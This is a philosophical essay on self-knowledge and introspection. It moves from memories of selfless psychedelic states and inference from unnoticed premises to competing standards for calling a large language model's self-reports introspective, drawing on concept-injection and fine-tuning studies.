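Lin questions whether a person who is self-conscious now can recall a totally selfless scene. People can recall what it was like to feel that a rubber hand was their own, but that illusion alters their sense of only one body part, so it doesn't show that they could recall a scene with no self at all. Lin also worries that "this is my memory" is a different thought from "this happened to me", and it isn't clear that having the first entitles anyone to the second. Millière and Newen's point about surrounding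 events partly answers this second worry, since an episode between two events in your life is presumably in your life too.

Lin also considers whether the person might have stored facts about the experience, such as that there was whiteness everywhere, without any thought of "I". They would have to work out later that these facts concerned their own experience. Lin doubts this because the reports show no sign of such reasoning. That is fairly weak evidence, as people often reason without saying so.

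### No self in the memory, or no self in the experience

Lin's most serious objection applies even if the person is remembering a real episode. People recall only part of any experience, so a memory with no self in it could come from an experience that had one. The sceptic can accept everything Millière and Newen say about ownership and still hold that the person had a sense of self during the episode but doesn't remember it.

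Recall can also add a sense of agency that the original experience lacked. Millière and Newen give the example of someone whose leg muscle twitched and who later remembers contracting it on purpose. They use the example to show that the presence of a self in a memory doesn't prove that there was one in the experience. But if recall can change this part of an experience, the absence of a self from a memory is also less reliable evidence that the experience lacked one.

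The shopper faces a simpler version of the problem. If the shopper pictures option B without a sticker, either B had no sticker or the shopper has forgotten it. The shopper might have noticed at the time that B had none, and could then remember that. Someone in a selfless state is unlikely to have noted "there is no self here", since that would seem to need the kind of self-representation that was missing. The person who took psilocybin said they did not realise they were losing their ego as it happened, and that on the way back they had no idea they had ever been in any other state. If remembering an episode *as* selfless requires having been aware at the time that it was, as Openshaw's preservationism implies, this person can only remember the episode and judge that it was selfless, which involves inferring that something was absent.

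The return to normal might provide better evidence. Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, interviewed 14 people at two ceremonies as soon as the drug had worn off. Over 30 to 60 minutes, the interviewers took each person through the experience moment by moment and steered them away from explaining it. One participant described feeling their shoulders again, wondering why there were people there, and then sensing a division between "me" and the space around. This person seems to have been aware of the change as it happened, and a self that appears at one moment was presumably not there, or not there in the same way, just before.

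But the participant might only have started to notice a faint sense of self that had never gone away, just as someone can suddenly notice that Block's pneumatic drill has been running all along. Anyone who thinks people can experience things without noticing them has to take this possibility seriously. The argument for unnoticed perception therefore makes reports of absence harder to defend, even though it helps in the case of the shopper with the sticker.

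Four of the 14 participants described the most extreme state, with no thought, no sense of space or time, and no bodily or narrative self. One of them said "I was not there" and also "I was everything". Timmermann and colleagues therefore describe the bodily self in this state as either absent or "universal and featureless". This person's words fit both having no self and having a self that has spread to include everything, which are quite different states.

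In the same study, five of the eight people at one ceremony, where the average dose was nearly twice as high, found parts of the experience impossible or very difficult to recall. The gaps came around the peak, when the selfless states also occurred. Timmermann and colleagues infer that such states may be more common than their figures suggest, because some people may have forgotten them. That is plausible, but forgetting could also have made some of the remembered states seem emptier than they were.

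*Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* (2025) interprets earlier work as suggesting that psychedelics impair recollection of events people experience under their influence, but may strengthen familiarity, the feeling of having met something before.

Together these could produce a sparse memory that still feels strongly like one's own. On Millière and Newen's account, an accurate memory of a selfless episode would seem much the same, so the person could not easily tell which kind of memory they had.

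Millière and Newen think that the burden of proof lies with defenders of the Ubiquity Thesis, who must explain why these reports deserve distrust. The sceptic has an explanation, at least for the drug cases. Losing detail is an ordinary failure of memory, the drug probably makes it more likely, and the loss would leave exactly the memory that the person reports. This explanation applies less well to meditation, where no drug disrupts memory, but meditators may have been taught to expect selflessness. Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026), in *Meditation and Self-Awareness*, accept meditation as evidence against the Ubiquity Thesis only when the practice is secular and unintentional, and they distinguish it from suggestion, trance and hallucination.

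A person can therefore truly report that a representation was absent even though nothing marked its absence at the time. It is less certain that the report would have differed if the representation had been present, and this probably depends on what was supposed to be missing. If the person had been worrying about their own safety at the peak, they might well have remembered it and not called the state selfless. But they might still have called it selfless if they had only a faint background sense of being someone. The reports are better evidence that the ordinary, conspicuous sense of self disappeared than that nothing of it remained. Similarly, a shopper who says "the brand never crossed my mind" would probably remember agonising over the brand, but could easily have missed a slight pull towards a familiar name.

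## Inference from premises that were never noticed

A shopper who says "the brand never crossed my mind" is probably assuming, without ever having put it into words, that they would remember if it had. This suggests another way to defend reports about unnoticed processes. The shopper cannot remember how much weight they gave to price, but people can infer facts that nobody has perceived, such as tomorrow's weather, so perhaps the shopper can infer that weight.

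The defence works by analogy:

1. A person can know something by inferring it from premises that never came to mind.
2. A self-report can rest in the same way on information inside the person that never came to mind.
3. So a self-report about an unnoticed process can be knowledge.

In this argument, a premise is a state with content, such as a belief or a perception. To infer is to reach a conclusion in response to such states.

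### Knowing without noticing the premises

As you wait at the post office, the clerk serving the person ahead of you strikes you as kind. You couldn't say why, but you are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel argues that you have inferred that she is kind, because your conclusion is only as good as the observations behind it. If she handles packages carefully out of habit, her care is a poor reason to think her kind, and your belief is worse for relying on it.

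In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies describes a case in which you go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that they will. You know this because of what you know about the forecast and your friend, although none of it came to mind overnight. Something similar must happen all the time when people are awake, because their conclusions often depend on many more things than the few they can attend to at once.

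Harman (1973), in *Thought*, asks what reasoning we would have to attribute to people to explain what they know, because it is easier to tell when someone knows something than when they have reasoned. Suppose Mary sees her friend Nogot drive up in a Ford, looks at his ownership certificate and concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot's Ford has just been repossessed, so her conclusion is true only because another friend, Havit, owns one. Mary doesn't know that one of her friends owns a Ford, and Harman explains this by attributing to her the intermediate conclusion that Nogot owns one. On Harman's principle, reasoning cannot give knowledge if it depends essentially on a false conclusion. The explanation works whether or not Mary spelled out the intermediate step.

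The same principle applies to self-reports based on unnoticed inferences. Suppose price did matter more to the shopper, and they conclude this because they seem to remember checking the price tags first. If they actually checked quality first, their report is true but isn't knowledge. However, a false belief about the details doesn't always prevent knowledge. Harman describes a man who thinks that gravity pulls the mercury down a barometer and then pulls rain out of the sky. He can still know that it is going to rain, because he also makes a weaker inference from the fact that falling barometers and rain normally go together. Similarly, a shopper with a mistaken theory of how they make decisions might still know that price matters more to them.

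In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) doubts that people are ever conscious of the activity of reasoning, as opposed to some of its intermediate and final results. If he is right, part of every inference goes unnoticed.

### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) sets a stricter requirement, called the taking condition. To infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Suppose you remember that it rained last night, know that rain makes the streets wet, and conclude that the streets are wet. You have inferred this only if you concluded it because you took the first two claims to support it.

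Boghossian argues that without the taking condition, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, we could not tell inference from one thought merely causing another. A depressed person might think "I am having so much fun" and then, out of habit, think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the person has not inferred anything. Smithies replies that the first thought probably just brings to mind something the person already believed. Smithies adds that the taking condition would not solve the problem, because taking one thing to support another could also trigger a conclusion by mere association.

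It is hard to say what taking could be. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why it cannot just be another premise. The Tortoise accepts two claims from Euclid:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept from premises A and B that two sides of a triangle are equal to each other, a conclusion called Z. The Tortoise first has him write down C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, but points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He is still adding premises months later, and the Tortoise has still not accepted Z. Each rule that Achilles adds as a premise creates the need for another rule. At some point, a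 thinker has to move from premises to a conclusion without another premise to justify the step.

Boghossian accepts this and considers other ways to understand taking. It might be an intuition that the premises support the conclusion, but then it is unclear how the intuition justifies drawing the conclusion without a further inference. It might consist in following a rule, but a thinker who consults a rule has to infer what it requires in each case. Automatic processes might instead apply the rule without the thinker consulting it. Boghossian allows that this may describe quick, automatic thinking, but not reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why they move from one belief to another. In later work, Boghossian grants that even the inference about the wet streets doesn't seem to involve a taking state.

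Wright (2012) concludes that we should drop the taking condition, which says that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and Smithies agrees. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to know who is there, presumably by inference, but is unlikely to have a concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian could say that some of these beliefs are intuitions that are caused by background beliefs but not inferred from them. But if your beliefs about a friend were only prejudices, you would not know that the friend was going to cancel the bike ride. Smithies infers that your conclusion depends on those beliefs for its justification, as well as being caused by them.

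Siegel considers a vaguer kind of taking, in which you think that *something* about the clerk supports the conclusion that she is kind. This fits how such judgements feel, but it reverses the order of explanation. The clerk's tone and manner led you to the conclusion, and you have the vague thought only because you responded to them.

Siegel and Smithies seem to be right that people can know things from premises they didn't notice, whether or not we call every such case inference. But both limit what can be a premise. Siegel sets aside transitions that start from states of early vision, which have no power to justify beliefs. Smithies suggests that a state may belong to the person, rather than to a subsystem in their brain, only if they could become conscious of its content. If the shopper's brain kept running totals for the two options but the shopper could never bring them to mind, those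 totals would not be the shopper's premises on this view.

### "I would have seen it"

Mazor's *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* discusses inferences in which the unnoticed premise is about the thinker's own mind. You can be confident that there is no glass of water on your desk. If someone asks how you know, you will probably say you can see that it isn't there. On Mazor's account, you infer this from not seeing a glass and from believing that you would have seen one if it had been there.

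The belief about your own perception matters because how confident you should be that there is no glass depends heavily on how good you are at spotting glasses. Suppose 100 desks have a glass and 100 don't, and you never see a glass that isn't there. If you spot 90% of the glasses, you will see no glass on 110 desks, and 100 of them have none. Not seeing a glass then makes it about 91% likely that there isn't one. If you spot only 20% of the glasses, you will see no glass on 180 desks, and the figure falls to about 56%, even though what you see is the same in both cases.

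People occasionally check this premise. Mazor imagines a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing, wonders whether their nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin. Detecting its scent makes them more confident that there are no durians nearby, even though the mandarin isn't evidence of what else the shop sells.

Mazor argues that the premise usually comes from a *self-model*, a simplified representation of one's own perception and thinking that can predict what one would experience in different situations. People often cannot report what is in it. For example, an orange shape stands out immediately among red and green ones, however many there are. People are just as quick to say that there is no orange shape, although then nothing stands out. They seem to rely on knowing that they would have noticed an orange shape immediately, but Mazor reports that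 they have no introspective access to this knowledge.

The self-model can also be wrong. An upside-down N stands out among normal Ns, but people take a long time to decide that there isn't one, as if they had to check every letter. Mazor suggests that their self-model doesn't represent how easily they would notice an upside-down N.

Strack, Förster and Werth tested whether such beliefs affect people's judgements about their own memories. They led some participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and others to believe the opposite. In a later memory test, those who thought common words were more memorable were more likely to say that a common word had not been on the list, presumably because they reasoned that they would have remembered it.

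The philosopher Anna Farennikova thinks people can perceive absence directly. If you return to your café table and your laptop is gone, the scene clashes with what you expected, and you seem to see its absence without any reasoning. Mazor replies that you would not see it as gone if a waiter were standing in front of the table, although that scene would clash with your expectations too. So you also have to take into account whether you could have seen the laptop. If inferences can go unnoticed, the speed of the experience is also poor evidence that you haven't made one.

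Whether every case involves a premise is less clear. Some models of visual search explain quick "no" answers with a threshold for how many items people check before giving up. Mazor treats such thresholds as reflecting explicit or implicit beliefs about how visible the target would be. But a threshold that people adjust through practice need not be a belief, any more than the shopper's 0.7 is.

The experiment by Strack and colleagues is better evidence for a premise, because changing what people believed changed their answers. Those participants could probably have stated the belief, though, since the experimenters had just given it to them. It is harder to tell a premise from a setting with the orange shape, where people cannot say what they are relying on. One test would be to show people unfamiliar kinds of display. People using a self-model could predict how visible the target would be,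 whereas those using a learned threshold would need practice to adjust it.

If the self-model supplies premises that nobody can bring to mind, Smithies's suggested limit on premises looks too strict, since people surely know that there is no glass on the desk. But the case also complicates the analogy with self-report, because people use information about their own minds to reach a conclusion about the desk and still can't report that information.

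### Turning a process into a premise

Siegel's examples raise the same difficulty. In one, you know that a clerk is kind, but you don't know that her tone of voice persuaded you. In another, someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza suddenly loses their appetite after one and concludes that the pizza is disgusting. They don't realise that they are responding partly to how salty it is and partly to being reminded of someone they dislike. If asked, they might say that it doesn't taste right, even if it tastes the same as always. In both cases, people draw a conclusion from premises they didn't notice, so they don't know how they reached it. To report the process accurately, they would have to make a further inference, with premises of its own.

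The main objection to the analogy is that the process cannot supply those premises just by taking place. A premise, such as "A is cheap", has content, so it can be true or false and can support a conclusion. The price weight of 0.7 is not a premise, because it only describes how the shopper gets from "A is cheap" and "B is better made" to buying A. It is more like the rule in Carroll's dialogue that takes a thinker from premises A and B to conclusion Z. The regress shows that at least some of what guides a thinker must do so without being a premise, and the weight seems to be an example.

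In *Movements of the Mind. Post 5*, Wu helps explain this difference by treating deducing as a mental action that depends on attention, and by distinguishing an action's inputs from its biases. The premises of a deduction are inputs, while a rule of logic can be a bias, which affects what the thinker attends to. For instance, students of logic learn to notice the form of an argument, and so see which steps are available. The regress starts only if the rule becomes another input. In these terms, the shopper's scores are inputs and the weight is a bias.

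Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* that when a rule is built into the structure of a thinker's mind, the thinker implicitly takes the rule's premises to support its conclusion. Even if the shopper implicitly takes A's cheapness to support buying it, that does not give them a premise about themselves. People can reason correctly by a rule of logic for years without being able to state it.

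The best reply to the objection is that a process can have effects that do have content, and the shopper can infer the weight from those. The shopper can produce such effects by, for example, imagining more choices. The shopper's two past choices put the price weight between 0.625 and 0.714. Suppose the shopper now imagines choosing between a product that scores 6 for price and 5 for quality and one that scores 5 and 7. With a weight of 0.7, the totals are 5.7 and 5.6, so the shopper leans slightly towards the first product. The two would tie at a weight of about 0.667, so leaning towards the first implies a higher weight and narrows the range to between 0.667 and 0.714. Similarly, a person can learn how stiff a spring is by pulling on it, although nothing in the spring represents its stiffness.

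The shopper would not have to do any arithmetic, or even notice each imagined choice. They might run through a few cases quickly and find themselves thinking that price matters more to them. The belief would depend on their actual weights, because a shopper with the opposite weights would lean the other way. Imagined choices could also reveal something about the steps the shopper follows, because one who always buys the cheapest product would never lean towards a product that costs more, however much better it was.

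This reply saves part of the analogy but gives up the idea that the process itself is a premise. It also depends on an assumption the shopper may never notice, that they choose in imagination as they do in the shop. Someone who likes to think of themselves as caring about quality might imagine choosing well-made products and then buy cheap ones. By Harman's principle, their report would not be knowledge even if it happened to be true. Imagined choices also reveal the weights the shopper has now, which may not be the ones they had last month. If two processes would lead to the same choice in every case, the shopper could not find out which one they use by imagining choices.

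### Reading our own minds as we read others'

The philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Peter Carruthers also think inference is central to self-knowledge, but they conclude that we learn about much of our own minds the way we learn about other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle emphasised outward behaviour. On his view, a shopper discovers that they care about price by noticing what they keep buying, as a friend could. But he allowed that people are aware of twinges, thrills and "silent soliloquies" that nobody else can observe.

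Carruthers gives this private evidence a larger role. On his view, people can introspect inner speech and visual images, but not beliefs and desires. They have to work those out by interpreting the speech and images together with their behaviour and the context. If the words "too expensive" run through the shopper's mind, the shopper has to interpret them much as if a friend had said them.

People rarely feel that they are interpreting themselves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik explains this as an "illusion of expertise". Strong chess players seem to see that a move is good because they no longer notice the knowledge behind the judgement, and we are all experts at attributing mental states. Gopnik's evidence is that children learn to attribute many mental states to themselves and to others at the same age. For example, after an experimenter has tricked them, children can report their own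 false belief no earlier than they can report someone else's. Researchers still dispute this evidence. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments with adults led them to a similar conclusion about how people identify the causes of their own judgements.

Gopnik's explanation fits well with the idea of unnoticed premises, since both allow an inference to feel like direct knowledge. Inferential views differ on what evidence the inference uses and whether that evidence is private. Suppose a friend had a complete recording of the shopper's behaviour. If Ryle is right that behaviour is the main evidence, the friend should be able to judge the shopper's motives about as well as the shopper can. If Carruthers is right, the friend would also need a record of the shopper's inner speech and imagery, but could then interpret it in the same way. A defender of unnoticed premises can say that the friend would still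 lack information that the shopper relies on but that never becomes conscious, such as the contents of a self-model or the results of imagined choices.

Private evidence can give Carruthers's shopper privileged access to their preference for cheap things. But if they interpret that evidence just as they would interpret a friend's words, most philosophers would not call this introspection. A language model could likewise have privileged access without introspecting, so tests that compare its self-reports with an outsider's predictions cannot by themselves show that it is introspecting.

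### Introspecting without a premise about oneself

Wu treats introspection as a mental action, like deduction, and describes a way to know some of one's own states without inferring them. In what Wu calls simple introspection, you look at a red square and attend to it just as you would to report "there is a red square", but you apply a different concept and report that you *see* a red square. The input is still a first-order representation of the square, and you refer to yourself only in the report. Your report is reliable when your perception of the square is reliable.

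Simple introspection might explain how a shopper gets from "A is cheap" to "I can see that A is cheap", but it doesn't extend easily to the weight, because a person can't attend to the weight, as simple introspection requires. Wu also thinks that people are effectively guessing when they report on things outside their attention, which would include a sticker they never noticed.

According to Wu, most introspection is complex and draws on several sources at once. When an optician asks which of two lenses makes a letter look blurrier, you compare what you see now with your memory of a moment ago. This comparison seems reliable, because the resulting glasses work. But when Wu asks audience members whether their peripheral vision is blurry, they disagree. Their experiences might differ, but Wu suggests they may instead be bringing different assumptions to the question.

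A shopper who imagines further choices would be doing something similarly complex, because they would also draw on memory and on beliefs about what kind of shopper they are. Two shoppers with the same weights could therefore give different reports if only one thinks of themselves as thrifty.

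## What a report must satisfy to count as introspection

A shopper who imagines making some choices and concludes "price matters more to me" has a belief that depends on the weights they actually use when choosing, but their report may or may not count as introspection. Researchers who study language models need a standard they can test, and they have proposed several. The shopper's report would count as introspection under some of these standards but not others.

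### Accurate, and caused by the state it describes

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) sets the least demanding standard. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. This standard fits theories such as Gopnik's, which hold that we learn about our own minds much as we learn about other people's.

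The definition excludes mimicry. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no way of doing, and was most likely an imitation of how people describe writing poems.

They do accept some reports about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, as introspection. A model cannot look up this setting. But a high temperature makes its sentences stranger, so a model that writes a sentence about elephants and then considers its style can sometimes tell whether the temperature is high or low. The setting causally affects the report through the sentence.

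By this standard, a shopper who works out their weights from old receipts is introspecting, because the weights caused the purchases and the purchases led to the report. A shopper who imagines making choices is also introspecting, but one who guesses from common opinion is not.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but intuitively this isn't introspection.

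### Better than an outsider could do

Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that introspection must give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is partly practical, since there is little point in asking a model about itself if an outside evaluator would do as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which you can usually recognise in yourself without watching what you do.

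The temperature reports fail this test. Song and colleagues asked four OpenAI and Google models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at various temperatures. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

A report based on the receipts also fails, because the friend can read them too. A report based on imagined choices is harder to classify. The friend can't see what the shopper imagines, but could ask the shopper to choose between the same hypothetical products and then do the same calculation. If that takes the friend no more computation than it takes the shopper, the shopper isn't introspecting by this standard. The standard makes sense if the aim is to decide whom to ask, though it seems odd that an ability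 should stop being introspection because the person who has it is willing to answer questions.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out a similar problem with the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, in which models reported the attribute weights behind their choices. An observer who saw only the conversation containing the report could not have known those weights, but one who could sample the model's choices could estimate them, as Plunkett and colleagues did. So whether the report counts as introspection depends on what the observer is allowed to do, and on how many choices the observer must sample to match a single report.

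Access that takes little computation and is unavailable to others may still not be enough for introspection. Song and colleagues mention a model with an efficient shortcut to the value of one of its neurons. This would meet their definition but doesn't seem like introspection, and they suggest excluding such low-level states.

### Representing the state as one's own

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

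1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to does not meet this criterion.
3. Internality: the causal influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that notices its strange earlier answers and concludes that someone has tampered with it does not qualify.
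4. Metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal representation of the state itself, which the model forms before or during the report.

Lindsey explains the need for the last criterion by imagining someone asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model might begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be true and its cause internal, but until the word was produced, nothing in the model would have represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

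Lindsey tests models by concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a known concept to their activations. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, since an urge to say "love" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same criteria by altering activations at a known position, leaving the visible text unchanged, and asking the model where the change was. It counts only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot draw on earlier words of that answer.

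A report based on the shopper's receipts does not meet the internality condition, but one based on choices imagined in the shopper's head does. If a model writes out its imagined choices before answering, its report fails the condition even if the user never sees what it wrote, because the model is reading its own output. Comșa and Shanahan would count that hidden monologue as introspection.

Binder and colleagues (2024) define introspection as access to facts about oneself that one could not derive from training data alone. Lindsey finds this too weak and prefers to reserve "introspection" for access to *states*, and to call knowledge of how one would behave self-modelling or self-simulation. "I'm leaning towards A" reports a state, but a price weight of 0.7 looks more like a fact about how the shopper behaves. This is another reason a report of the weight might not count as introspection,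 however the shopper arrived at it.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which is their version of privileged access. It must also come from second-order computation, which uses representations about the system's first-order representations. They intend these conditions for the claim that models can inspect their own states through a kind of inner sense or higher-order thought, and they accept that inferential views such as Carruthers's are easier to satisfy.

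Singh and colleagues don't consider privileged access enough for introspection, because everything a model does uses its internal activations. A model uses them to judge whether a film review is positive, for example, and nobody calls this introspection. They compare the difference between using activations and introspecting to one between computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a *reflective* program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

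They also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation pattern passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and would have an internal cause, but the rule need not represent the activations as the system's own. Such a rule could also output "yes" when the system is asked about unexpected thoughts, which weakens Lindsey's indirect argument.

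No behavioural test settles whether a state is about another state, but Singh and colleagues suggest what would count as evidence. Suppose some state of the shopper seems to represent "I'm giving price a lot of weight". That state should appear when they choose a flat as well as when they choose groceries. The shopper should be able to use it, for example to correct for their thrift when buying a present. The state should also track the weight itself rather than something that usually goes with it, such as the sight of low prices.

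The table compares five ways the shopper might come to give the true report "price mattered more". In the fourth, a heavy weight on price simply causes the shopper to say those words.

| Source of the report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common opinion | No | No | No | No |
| Old receipts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imagined choices | Yes | Only if the friend can't do as well by asking | Perhaps, if the shopper registers how they lean | Perhaps, if the shopper represents the leaning as their own |
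| A direct link from weight to words | Yes | Yes, if it beats the friend | No | No |
| An inner state that represents the weight as the shopper's own | Yes | Yes, if it beats the friend | Yes, if a weight counts as a state | Yes |

### Forming the representation when the question comes

Nothing represented the weight while the shopper was choosing. If introspection needs a second-order representation, this rules out an introspective report of the weight only if that representation has to exist while the process is running. Lindsey requires it to exist before or during the report, and Singh and colleagues don't specify a time, so it could form after the friend asks.

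Dienes and Perner's view also allows this, because it requires a system to represent certain things together but doesn't require it to have represented any of them earlier. A single new state could represent both the weight and the fact that it is the shopper's.

A language model could form such a state, a representation of its own processing, in one of the layers it runs through between the end of the question and the first word of the answer. The shift towards earlier layers that Atkinson and colleagues found fits this idea, although the information that moved need not have been second-order.

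Information about the fact must still reach the new representation. When a model is asked about an earlier step in the same conversation, its attention heads can draw on the activations from that step, so it might recover something like a running total for option A. But a decision weight that exists only in how the model chooses has no activation of its own to recover. The model would have to run at least part of the process again and register the result, as the shopper does by imagining choices.

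The second-order requirement excludes only reports in which nothing represents the state until the report is made. E. M. Forster's question "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?", which Comșa and Shanahan put at the head of their paper, describes that situation. A shopper who reads their receipts and thinks "I must care about price" meets the requirement, because they have a second-order representation before they say anything. A representation formed this late does seem, in the shopper's case, to be just a conclusion about the process, but their report is excluded because they have no private way of knowing that they care about price.

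It seems better to let the second-order representation form when the question is asked, and to check whether the process itself or a general theory of shoppers shaped it. Requiring the representation to accompany the process would exclude reports of unrepresented processes by definition, but it would also exclude many other reports. These include Wu's simple introspection, which starts from a state that is only about the red square and is one of the most ordinary ways in which people report their own minds.

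### Whose state the report describes

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that light standards for introspection leave out what makes it a source of self-knowledge. Zakharova criticises Comșa and Shanahan's definition and an earlier one by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish. Kammerer and Frankish hold that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

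Zakharova's first challenge is that a language model has no lasting subject that could introspect. A fictional character's diary can be full of self-examination even though no character exists to do it. The diary at least has an author, but Zakharova doubts that a chatbot's text has even an author behind it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that successive steps of a conversation may run on different parts of a model in different data centres. Derek Parfit thought that a person could persist without any deeper self, but he still required the right causal connections between earlier and later mental states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Zakharova regards the chat history, which the model rereads at every turn, as an external record that cannot supply those connections.

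Comșa and Shanahan partly avoid this problem by asking for the sentence and the report in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. Within a response, a model's later steps also draw on activations from its earlier ones, not only on the text. Zakharova allows that a subject might conceivably exist, and introspect, for just one run through the layers. If so, a report of a current state could meet Lindsey's criteria without a lasting subject. The challenge is more serious for reports about earlier conversations or a stable character.

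The next challenge concerns mistakes about *who* is in a state. You can be wrong about whether you are hungry, but as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, if you are aware of hunger in the usual way, you can't sensibly wonder whose hunger it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The temperature reports lack this immunity, because a model can infer from a wild sentence about elephants that someone's temperature is high without identifying whose. Similarly, a person who rereads a muddled paragraph might infer that its writer was anxious, and the inference would work equally well if somebody else had written it.

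This is a good objection to the temperature example and to the receipts, which might belong to the shopper's flatmate. It has less force against a report that meets Lindsey's internality criterion, because the information then comes through a route that normally carries only the model's own activations. The route is not foolproof, since researchers can copy activations from one run into another, but philosophers disagree about similar cases in people. If someone else's past caused your apparent memory, Gareth Evans would say that you were not really remembering, rather than that you were remembering but had mistaken whose past it was.

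Finally, Zakharova argues that the light standards cannot separate introspection from ordinary self-regulation. The body monitors its own temperature and sweats to control it. A smart heating system tracks every room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but neither it nor the body introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that thermostat readings are not mental states, but their definition doesn't require a system to represent its mental states *as* mental. Zakharova imagines a heating system whose readings happen to match a person's moods, and objects that under this definition the person could "introspect" by checking the thermostat.

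The heating example isn't a problem for the stricter standards, because they require the system to represent the state as its own. The example is therefore a reason to adopt something like Singh and colleagues' second condition, rather than to think that models can't introspect.

### What training rewards

Even if a model could in principle meet a strict standard, training may not encourage it to develop the ability. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues this by going through the stages of training. Examining its own activations would not obviously help a model predict the next word in someone else's text or learn which answers users like. When training rewards answers that pass an automatic check, introspection might help a model notice errors in its reasoning, but so would rereading that reasoning.

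When a model writes "I", it also may not be referring to itself. In a Reddit thread, one user might ask another what they see when they look inward, and the reply might begin "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". A model predicting the next word has no reason to consult its own perception, because "I" refers to the user who is replying. Conversations with an AI assistant look much like such threads, so a model might be able to introspect but never do so when writing the assistant's lines.

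Accurate self-description isn't enough to show introspection, because the behaviour and the description can have a common cause. A model that knows about Spider-Man can predict, without access to his mind, that he will say he values justice and that he will refuse to join the Green Goblin. Likewise, fine-tuning on risky choices might create something like the description "the assistant likes risks", which then shapes both the model's choices and its account of itself. That account would meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion if the description counts as the internal state it reports. Whether the account is second-order depends on whether the model treats the assistant as itself.

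Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, are somewhat more optimistic that ordinary training can produce introspection. They note that models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to answer a question correctly, which may involve assessing their own internal evidence. Models also now train on text by other AI systems, and working out what they would say themselves could help them predict it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* replies that judging one's own uncertainty doesn't require anything as robust as introspection. Both papers agree that deliberately training models to introspect might succeed where ordinary training does not.

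### Training a model to introspect, and checking the result

Perez and Long want to know whether AI systems have morally important states such as pain or desire, and their method starts with questions whose answers researchers can check. Some concern abilities, such as how accurately the model answers questions on a topic. Others concern internal processes, such as which part of the input most influenced an answer, or whether the model looked for wheels when deciding if a picture showed a car. Researchers would need tools for examining the network to check many of these answers. They would train the model on some kinds of question and test it on others.

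Training should also make it harder for the model to answer without introspecting. Perez and Long suggest removing text that describes the model from its training data, and limiting the step-by-step reasoning that would let it analyze its own outputs. They would also compare the model with a control trained on similar questions that don't call for introspection. For example, one model would learn to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and the control "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the two give different self-reports, that may reflect what the first model learned from its own states. Perez and Long would also check whether answers stay consistent when the wording changes, and whether plausible internal states help cause them.

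This method meets much of the argument from training, because it rewards the model for being right about itself, and the answers are correct only if "you" in the question means this model. The held-back questions address another worry in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, that a model might learn a separate trick for each internal state rather than a general ability. But the method does not provide a lasting subject.

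*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites several studies that trained models to report their internal states. In one, Plunkett and colleagues trained models on examples of accurate self-report, and the models also became better at reporting weights that fine-tuning had not given them. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is some evidence of a general skill. Singh and colleagues still leave fine-tuned models out of their own tests, because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal an existing ability. Comșa and Shanahan worry that researchers could build an apparently introspective model but not know how its states cause its reports.

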